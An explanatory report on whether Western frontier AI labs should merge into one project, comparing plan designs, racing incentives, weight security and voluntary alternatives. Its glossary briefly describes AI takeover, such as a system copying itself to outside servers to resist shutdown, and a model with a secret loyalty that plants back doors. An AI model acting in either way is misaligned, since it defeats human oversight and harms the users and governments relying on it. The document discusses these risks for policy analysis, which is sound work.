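# Should Western Frontier AI Labs Be Merged into One Project? How to Assess the Security Case

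## The proposal to merge and the background needed to judge it

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence, and most of those outside China are American. Since 2024, analysts, officials and the heads of some of these companies have discussed whether to merge the Western companies into one project. Supporters expect a single organisation to guard its technology better against theft, face less pressure to hurry and follow one set of safety rules. Opponents fear how it could use its power without a comparable rival to check it, and they add that the merger itself would take time and money.

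### The labs, and what a merger would join

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Three Western companies clearly qualified at the end of 2026. In *AI #195*, a November issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz lists their latest models: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. He puts Astra level with Fable on one broad index of capability and three points behind it on another, so the leaders are close.

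Below these three, the boundary is less clear. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models, and a proposal has to include or exclude them. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that Meta already opposes a much looser arrangement, a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up, on the ground that it would protect the three biggest labs from smaller competitors. Europe's strongest candidate is Mistral, in Paris. Marchandon's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes it as the continent's best chance of catching up, which implies that it is behind the frontier for now.

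A merger would join four things, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can join them.

Staff come first, because much of the skill in training a model is in people's heads and no merger agreement can oblige a researcher to work for the new organisation. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's AI lab was restructuring after model delays and a string of prominent departures.

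The labs' existing contracts make their chips harder to combine than they look. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with suppliers that include Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI alone at up to $120.5 billion. Some of these labs therefore already rent computing from one another, and a merged project would inherit those leases.

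*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and anyone may download those and run them on their own hardware. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could run it in the same way.

The last issue is who decides whether a model is safe enough to sell or must wait. Each company now settles this under its own governance rules, some of which are unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes a trust of people with no financial stake in the company who generally elect a majority of its directors, while the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A merger would replace these rules, and the most important part of any merger proposal is what it would replace them with.

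### The terms of the debate

*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, including the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers. A *single project* is an arrangement in which only one organisation in the US and allied countries may develop the most capable AI. Under today's arrangement, *several projects*, more than one organisation may do so. That would still be the case if the law required every lab to pass the same tests.

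The *comparison case* is what would probably happen without a merger. If Congress were about to require strong security of every lab anyway, a merger that brought the same security would add little security, however bad it is now.

*Proliferation* is the spread of dangerous AI to many actors, as when a criminal group obtains stolen weights and passes them on to others. The *attack surface* is all the systems, sites and people through which an attacker could get in, such as a log-in server or an engineer in debt who could be bribed. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) distinguishes two parts of the attack surface. One part grows with the number of projects, since three labs run three sets of security systems, and the rest grows with total size, since every employee and building is a possible way in, however many projects there are.

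People use the vocabulary of racing loosely. A *race to the bottom* is competition that makes labs cut safety work, as when one lab shortens a two-month test to two weeks because a rival has announced a launch date. A *race to the top* is competition that makes labs try to outdo each other on safety. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a recruiting example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that Anthropic's own standard is high enough to be worth racing towards, and he suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

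A *lead* is the time by which one country's AI development is ahead of another's. If American labs are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they can spend some of those months on testing and still be first. If a Chinese agency steals their model weights, they lose most of that lead in a day. *Compute pooling* means combining several labs' AI chips under one developer. If three labs each train a similar model on a third of the chips, pooling could let them train one model on all the chips and either finish sooner or build a larger model. Pooling might therefore lengthen the lead, which would leave more time for precautions such as testing.

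The remaining terms concern what could go badly wrong. *AI takeover* means AI systems escaping human control and gaining power over people. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers, earn money there and use it to keep anyone from shutting it down. An *AI-enabled coup* is an unlawful seizure of power by a small group that controls advanced AI, such as a president who loses an election and stays in office by using hacking systems that nobody else has. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Such a model might write sound code for every customer but leave a back door for its maker's chief executive whenever it works on government systems. A *correlated failure* is a fault that defeats several safeguards at once because they share a cause. If one project screens all its models with the same monitoring program, a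 blind spot in that program affects all of them. The *changeover* is the period between the decision to merge and a working single project, for example a year in which two security teams with different rules move weights between each other's data centres.

### The argument in its general form

Most security arguments for a merger follow the same reasoning. Careful development is slower than careless development. Each lab would accept the delay if its rivals did too, but it cannot see inside them and does not trust them, so it hurries. The others reason the same way and hurry as well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this to the nuclear arms race, since taking part may benefit each participant for a while but leaves all of them worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates the premise that unsafe development is faster and adds that racing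 leads to secrecy. Secrecy gives each lab less reason to trust the others.

An illustrative calculation shows how little distrust it takes to make a lab rush. Suppose a lab gets 4 points if it and all its rivals are careful, 3 if it rushes while all its rivals are careful, 1 if it and at least one rival rush, and 0 if it is careful while at least one rival rushes. Let $p$ be the lab's estimate of the probability that every rival is careful. The expected score is $4p$ for being careful and $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ for rushing, so being careful scores higher only if $p$ is above one half.

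Suppose the lab thinks each rival is 80% likely to be careful, independently of the others. With one rival, $p$ is 0.8 and the lab takes its time. With four, $p$ is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41, and the lab rushes, even though it thinks each rival will probably be careful and would most like everyone to be. If the labs merged into a single project, they would not need to estimate $p$.

The problem changes if rushing past careful rivals is worth 5 points instead of 3 because the winner takes the market. Rushing is then worth $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$, which is more than the $4p$ from being careful whatever $p$ is, so no amount of trust helps. Under the first set of numbers, inspectors who could vouch for each lab to the others might be enough. Under the second, a law with penalties or a merger would have to change the pay-offs. Advocates of a merger often treat the second case as obviously the real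 one but seldom show that it is.

A similar argument applies to security spending. Strict protection of model weights slows researchers down, so a lab that adopts it alone falls behind. Also, if a lab skimps on security and loses its weights to China, every Western lab loses its lead, and the lab that skimped bears only part of the damage. Each lab therefore spends less on security than the labs would collectively want.

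Some direct evidence suggests that this describes the actual labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in October that the company must not lose ground to competitors. Both statements deserve some skepticism, because it is convenient for a company to believe that its rivals leave it no choice.

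At least one lab has slowed down on its own, so the claim that none can is false. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. No law required the delay and no rival had promised to do the same. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and their margin over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a few months means three, six weeks is about half the gap between the American labs. The defensible claim is that a lab can slow down alone by some fraction of its lead over the next lab,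 which may be far less than safety needs.

Even if rivalry causes the trouble, a single authority may not cure it. Teams inside one project can still race each other, as Forethought points out, and the project may also have a rival abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with today's light regulation on four dangers. It rates the danger of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because fewer people would get hold of the technology. Loss of control, which this report calls AI takeover, is rated high under both. The dangers of war and of a lasting bad regime both rise from middling to high under a national project. These are the judgements of two researchers who want a worldwide halt to frontier AI, and the project they have in mind is a government racing for dominance, so the ratings do not carry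 over to every merger. They do show that "security" covers several dangers, and that one arrangement can reduce some of them and increase others.

The reasoning matches Thomas Hobbes's argument for the state. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people who cannot trust one another live in constant readiness to fight, so they hand their power to one sovereign, which removes their reason to fight. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) had already applied his idea of the sovereign, the Leviathan, to groups of AI agents that police each other, and it warned about concentrated power. The argument for a merger does not explain what would restrain the single project, just as Hobbes's does not explain what restrains the sovereign.

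### From the Manhattan Project proposals to OpenAI's internal discussion

The idea took its present form in 2024. In February, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discussed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together, and warned that an oppressive government might monopolise the technology through it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, then described an American government race to superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a passage quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Forethought's note, published on 3 December 2024, tentatively concluded against centralising. The following January, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argued that the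 assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. Barnett and Scher followed in May, and in July *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compared companies, national governments and a US-led allied project as developers. In September 2026, while Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the plan for a joint standards body, which would not require a merger. In the week of 13 October, Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* made the talk public on 19 October, the date given in Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. One endgame was the "Demis plan", which Altman named after Demis Hassabis, who had stepped down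 as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August. Under this plan, the main labs would merge or would work through one international consortium that supplied models to its member countries. Altman reportedly preferred another of the three, an international inspectorate, and Infobae adds that OpenAI means to choose within a year which of them to back.

### The steps of an assessment

Anyone judging a concrete proposal should first establish what kind of merger it is, because a company takeover and a government programme have little in common. They should then ask what the labs and governments could achieve without merging, for example through regulation or shared security. Only gains beyond that count in favour of a merger.

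The first estimate is how a merger would affect the theft of model weights, because theft can wipe out a lead. The next two are its effects on racing among the Western labs and on the race with China, which may well be opposite. The last step is to compare one safety standard with several independent checks, because any mistake in a single standard would apply as widely as its benefits.

All these estimates are partly guesswork, so the next step is to test them against cases where governments or companies did concentrate an industry. Advocates cite the Manhattan Project, but the less famous mergers in defence, aircraft and rocket launch are more like a merger of AI companies. After these tests, the assessment should also account for the transition, which proposals tend to treat as instant. Both steps are needed before weighing concentrated power against reduced racing and reaching a conclusion.

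## Establish what kind of merger is proposed

People use the phrase "one project" for at least six different plans, and only one starts with the labs themselves merging. The others would leave the labs as contractors, resellers of a shared model, or companies without chips.

The plans differ in who would own or control the project, and in which countries and companies would belong to it. Some projects would develop whole systems, while others would do one stage of the work. The plans also differ in what would happen to a lab that preferred to carry on alone. If that lab could still train frontier models, the plan would not create a single project, whatever its name.

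| Plan | Owner | Members | Scope | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's programme | Companies stay private | Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Reaching AGI | Government orders take priority; labs may still train their own models |
| State project | US government controls it; labs may stay private on paper | United States | Reaching AGI | Government takes the chips that private labs need |
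| Allied partnership | Governments and companies jointly | US, allies and companies | Frontier training runs | Access to chips as a reward; remaining projects join late |
| Pre-training project | Not settled | Not settled | Pre-training and safety assessment | Nobody else may pre-train larger models |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Shareholders, with the US at 52% | Nine founding countries; others may join | Frontier training, contracted to one or more firms | Members ban outside frontier training; countries that refuse lose AI trade |
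| "Demis plan" | Not settled | The main labs; participating countries receive models | Frontier models | Not settled |

The gaps in the table matter because someone who defends a plan that leaves ownership unsettled has probably imagined an owner, and the listener may have imagined a different one.

### Government contracts and government control

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts government orders at the front of the queue. The report called this a "Manhattan Project", a phrase that suggests one secret government organisation, but it did not propose merging the companies or stopping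 any of them from training its own models.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, confirmed this reading in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the government had also built the atomic bomb and reached the moon through contracts with industry.

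Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised the recommendation the week it came out, in Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered*. He pointed out that a DX rating does not let the government seize anything, but would give it first call on every chip Nvidia sells and on the chips already running in American data centres. He thought this came close to a command economy for AI. He also noted that the commissioners, in a report of nearly 800 pages, did not say who would lead the programme, whether the top labs would merge, who would choose between the labs' different technical approaches, or whether the labs' many foreign employees could stay. Ball suspected that someone had slipped the passage in to test reactions, partly because he could find the term AGI nowhere else in the report.

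So the commission's programme keeps several projects and gives them more money. People quote it in support of a single project, but it doesn't propose one.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, goes much further and examines a project under the direct control of the US government. The government could gain this control without buying the labs, by using emergency powers over industrial supplies to claim the computing power that frontier training needs. The companies would formally remain private, but nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She adds that it is disputed whether the law allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

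She proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous but takes no position on whether it is a good idea. Her main safeguard is a board of technical experts that Congress would give the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency halt, and work would stop at set checkpoints until the team had shown that the next stage was safe. She also wants the project to be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely.

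These are recommendations, and a real government project might adopt none of them. Advocates who say a state project would be carefully supervised should be able to cite the clause in the bill that establishes that supervision.

### Projects shared with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States would lead but share control with allied governments and companies. The partnership would carry out frontier training runs at heavily guarded sites. It would begin with an agreement on a pilot project, then run the pilot and increase investment depending on how it went. It would "fold in" the remaining projects only in the fourth phase, and seek agreements with adversaries in the fifth.

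That order is prudent, but it delays the benefits of a merger. During the first three phases the partnership would be one more developer alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the number of projects would rise before it fell. Belfield warns that building the institutions he describes could take years or decades, and the partnership is the most ambitious of them.

He also expects training runs to become so expensive that only the richest companies and states can pay for them, which would leave a choice between technology giants, single governments and a joint project. He concedes that his case would be much weaker if making models larger stopped improving them or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Private labs have so far been able to pay, as the size of Anthropic's computing commitments shows, so cost has not yet forced anyone into a partnership.

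The philosopher William MacAskill has worked out an international project in more detail, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

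The member countries would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

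Several labs could therefore survive under this plan as rival contractors. It is still a single project, because one board decides which models get trained, but the labs might keep competing, less intensely, for the next contract.

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. He would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and offer the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about what values to train into the models, whether to release their weights and whether to deploy them would need two thirds of the vote and the consent of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.

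How much this restrains the United States depends on how the treaty counts shares that cannot vote. If they count towards the total, all the founders together have 67%, barely above the two-thirds threshold, so the United States would need nearly all its partners or some votes from non-founders. If they don't count and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and meets the threshold alone. The founders' separate consent would then be the only remaining voting check on the largest decisions.

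MacAskill adds physical checks in case the votes fail. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch to shut the centres down. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. He acknowledges that more members would mean more bureaucracy and might make security harder, and he worries that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private labs would. He tentatively prefers the plan to the feasible alternatives, but says he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics.

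### A project that only pre-trains

A single project could also do only part of the work. In *pre-training*, a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and do particular jobs, and build products around it. Under this plan, one project would only pre-train the models, assess them for catastrophic risks and do the further training needed for those two tasks. More than five competing companies would adapt the models, sell access to them and check that each product was safe for its purpose. One company might turn the shared model into a tool for hospitals while another used it to write software.

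This design is attractive because the project could not charge customers monopoly prices or shape products to its own advantage, and the companies would have no reason to race each other in pre-training. But if companies could make a model much more capable through further training, they would race to do that instead. The rules would then have to limit further training as well, and the project would take over more of the work it was supposed to leave to the market. The later section on concentrated power considers whether the limits on the project would contain its power.

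This limits the project's scope but doesn't specify its owner or members. A government could run such a project, and so could the shareholders of MacAskill's organisation, so the plan would have some of the strengths and weaknesses of whichever owner it gets.

### Altman's three endgames

Of Altman's three endgames, the "Demis plan" is closest to an ordinary merger, since it would join the main labs in a project modelled on CERN. Another endgame is an international inspectorate, modelled on the UN's nuclear energy agency, that would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing, according to Infobae. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single developer would build an AI that improves itself, become far richer than its competitors and cut them off from chips. Altman called that outcome terrible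 and reportedly included it only for completeness.

The Eliezer plan also ends with a single project, but one that nobody would have agreed to. Comparing a merger only with today's rivalry between labs overlooks that this rivalry could produce a monopoly.

The evidence that Altman prefers the inspectorate is second-hand. The Information broke the story, and both The News and Inc. Russia attribute its account to unnamed people familiar with the matter. But the reported preference fits what he has said in public. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. In July he said on a podcast that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to hold more power than the rest of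 the world combined, even if that brought some safety in the short term. The reported preference is therefore credible, though he expressed it at a staff meeting as a choice among three options. Inc. Russia adds that he complained at the meeting that few proposals for a speed limit exist and few of those could work.

The accounts of the Demis plan leave open whether the labs would merge or only form a consortium. In a merger the labs would stop being separate companies, while in a consortium Google might keep its staff, chips and owners and do some research with the other labs.

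CERN resembles the consortium more than the merger. Most of the physicists who use its accelerators work for universities and institutes elsewhere and take their data back with them. CERN's founding convention also requires it to make its results public, which a project meant to protect model weights from theft could not do. We can learn something about shared funding and equipment from the comparison, but very little about security.

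The name "Demis plan" also does not prove that Demis Hassabis wants a merger now. Inc. Russia traces the plan to a CERN-like organisation that he talked about roughly ten years ago. In July 2026 he called for a standards body (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). In October he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Infobae misleadingly describes the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning as a reduced version of the Demis plan. A body that sets rules for separate labs is an alternative to merging them.

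Hassabis could not commit Google's lab to a merger by himself; the board and shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, would have to agree. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) reports that since August he has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab day to day.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

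In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that could have reduced the number of projects without a treaty or a takeover. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

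The promise was weaker than it sounds because OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and no other lab had to do the same. If Anthropic had come close to AGI and OpenAI had kept its word, the two would have worked together while Google carried on alone. The trigger also depends on one lab being visibly ahead, and the leading labs are now close to level.

By 2026 OpenAI was describing its commitments differently. In April Altman published five new principles, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* summarises. He accepted that OpenAI might at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before moving forward. He did not say that OpenAI would stop competing, and in one of the principles it reserves the right to change course. In June OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles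 guide its work and its public policy.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers the 2018 clause binding. This may soon matter in practice, because Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, which is close to the charter's trigger. Nobody assessing a merger should count on OpenAI stepping aside while its chief executive tells staff that it must not lose ground.

### The dispute over public ownership

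Some people want the government to own the labs outright. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that a few rich men control a weapon of mass destruction and that the government should take their companies without paying for them. He regards this as a question of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act, the law the defence secretary threatened to use against Anthropic in February, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

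Ackerman's evidence is uneven. He cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and he interprets this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms legal. His claim that outsiders cannot see into the labs is stronger. When a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, the public cannot tell whether this is a sincere warning or promotion before a sale of shares.

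Public ownership might not solve that problem, since a state lab could be even more secretive than a private one. Ackerman also objects that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and seizing them under a defence law could embed them more deeply.

Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and he rejects them all. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking shares with some of them. Thierer mainly argues that competition is how an industry discovers which technical approaches and products work. Because nobody knows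 this in advance, he expects officials who choose among them to choose badly and the industry to stagnate. He thinks general taxes and regulation would deal with the real problems with fewer drawbacks.

Thierer's argument is strong against a state monopoly but much weaker against equity stakes. A government could own half each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business and leave the three to compete, which would keep most of the discovery he values. He also has no answer here to the race to the bottom that worries advocates of a merger.

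Ackerman and Thierer are mainly arguing about who should own the labs, not how many there should be. Ackerman's argument gives no reason to merge them, because a state can own three rival labs. Thierer's argument applies to a private merger as much as a public one, since either would end the competition. Altman said in March that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory" but that he wanted a close partnership with governments, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

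### Defending one plan with the merits of another

Because so many plans share one name, people can easily defend one with the merits of another. Suppose a senator proposes the commission's contract programme and tells her colleagues that it would be quick, because the government only has to sign contracts. She then claims benefits that belong to other plans, saying that it would end the race, so the labs could be more careful, and that America's allies would act as a check on the project.

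Her first claim is about her own plan, but the other two are about MacAskill's, in which members ban training outside the project and founding countries can block the largest decisions. Under her contracts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep racing, and allies would have no vote.

An example shows what she has mixed up. Suppose each of the three labs has 100 units of computing and the programme pays for 50 more each. All three then have 150, so none has gained on the others and none can slow down more safely than before. Under MacAskill's plan, one board would direct all 450 units. It could put 300 into a training run twice as large as any single lab could manage and use the other 150 for testing, and no Western rival could overtake it in the meantime. But nine governments would first have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the senator would lose her plan's real advantage, which is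 speed.

Opponents also confuse the proposals. They attack MacAskill's project as a reckless race because the commission wrote of "racing to" AGI, although he wants a monopoly largely so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. They could fairly object to his own design on the grounds that its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which he admits and says he would accept in return for more control.

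The remedy is to fill in a row of the table for the actual proposal and identify which entry each claimed benefit depends on. Reducing racing between labs depends on compulsion, and checks on Washington depend on who the members are and how they vote. The row needs checking again whenever the proposal changes. For example, if Congress dropped a ban on outside training to win Meta's support, the sponsors could no longer claim that the merger would reduce racing.

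## Establish what could be had without merging

The fair comparison for a merger is the best arrangement that several projects could realistically reach. For example, a law could let outside experts watch all frontier training at three separate labs, so a senator who wants a merger for that purpose can claim at most the convenience of sending the experts to one place.

One fair rule for judging which alternatives to a merger are realistic is to assume the same political will on both sides. Forcing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to combine would take a far more intrusive law than requiring each of them to pass safety tests, so a Congress willing to do the first could presumably do the second. The rule can fail after a disaster, when a frightened government might seize the labs but lack the patience to write good regulation. Forethought concedes that good regulation is hard, especially in a field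 as young as catastrophic risk from AI, but points out that a good single project and well-regulated separate labs both depend on the US government doing its job well. Doubts about the government's competence therefore count against both options.

Several arrangements already exist or have detailed proposals behind them. They differ most in who could enforce them.

| Arrangement | What labs would do | Who could enforce it | State in early December 2026 |
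|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Monitor models, hire outside auditors, set up a board committee | Nobody | Six companies have signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Each lab, over itself | Under way, with less access than promised |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Follow common rules on tests, incident reports and auditors | Not settled | Launch planned by early 2027 |
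| Paris call | Allow some independent tests, give early warnings, shut down failing systems | Unclear | Ten companies have signed, but not Google or Meta |
| Amodei's five principles | Pass tests and audits, and wait before using a new model to build the next | A federal regulator | Outline for a law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Stop at agreed thresholds until safeguards are in place | Not settled | Proposal |
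| Australia's planned law | Secure models, admit evaluators, report incidents | A new regulator with penalties | Announcement, no bill yet |

### What the labs have already promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest support. President Trump signed it at the end of September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, check that they behave as intended and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors check that these controls work.

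Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't cover how fast labs may advance or how well they must guard their model weights. They do include the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day.

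This weakness probably explains the wide support. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He could sign and praise the accord because it leaves each company in charge of itself.

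In October Gizmodo reported that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord gives the force no legal duties to enforce, so an assessor should give it little weight until a law or an order defines what the force can make a lab do.

Embedded evaluators examine fewer companies in more depth. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside specialists, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI made the same commitment.

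Evaluators are in a weaker position than bank supervisors, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Mowshowitz thinks neither lab has given evaluators the full access it promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. A law wouldn't remove that problem, though it could settle which secrets a lab may withhold. A merger would remove one part of it, the fear that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival Western lab.

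Two international pledges broaden the commitments without strengthening them much. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and seven more companies. The United States and China did not sign. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III. A lab can sign several such documents without changing much, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of what separate labs can achieve.

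### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a more permanent body to set AI standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

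The three labs first wanted federal oversight. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator but stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang objected publicly. It then told the labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The labs now plan a private body that would support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out what their voluntary promises require and certify auditors.

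Its founders disagree about how much it should do. Some want it to test models itself, because they doubt that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models, has the resources to do it. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. The founders also have no firm definition of a frontier model. They expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, though a model that reached the threshold could come under the standards later.

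Critics object to the plan on two grounds. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. Others think the proposed standards authority would be too weak. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites Bill Gates's view that self-regulation is not enough and notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain undefined.

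Both criticisms could be right, since a standards body can burden small competitors while going easy on its founders. The comparison with FINRA also leaves out that FINRA's power comes from the law. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it, so a broker it expels can lose his livelihood. Without a similar law, a lab that disliked a ruling of the Standards Authority could resign. Advocates of a merger can fairly say that the Authority, as planned, would not stop a determined lab from racing, but that objection doesn't apply to a version with legal backing, which the labs asked for first.

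### What Amodei and OpenAI want added

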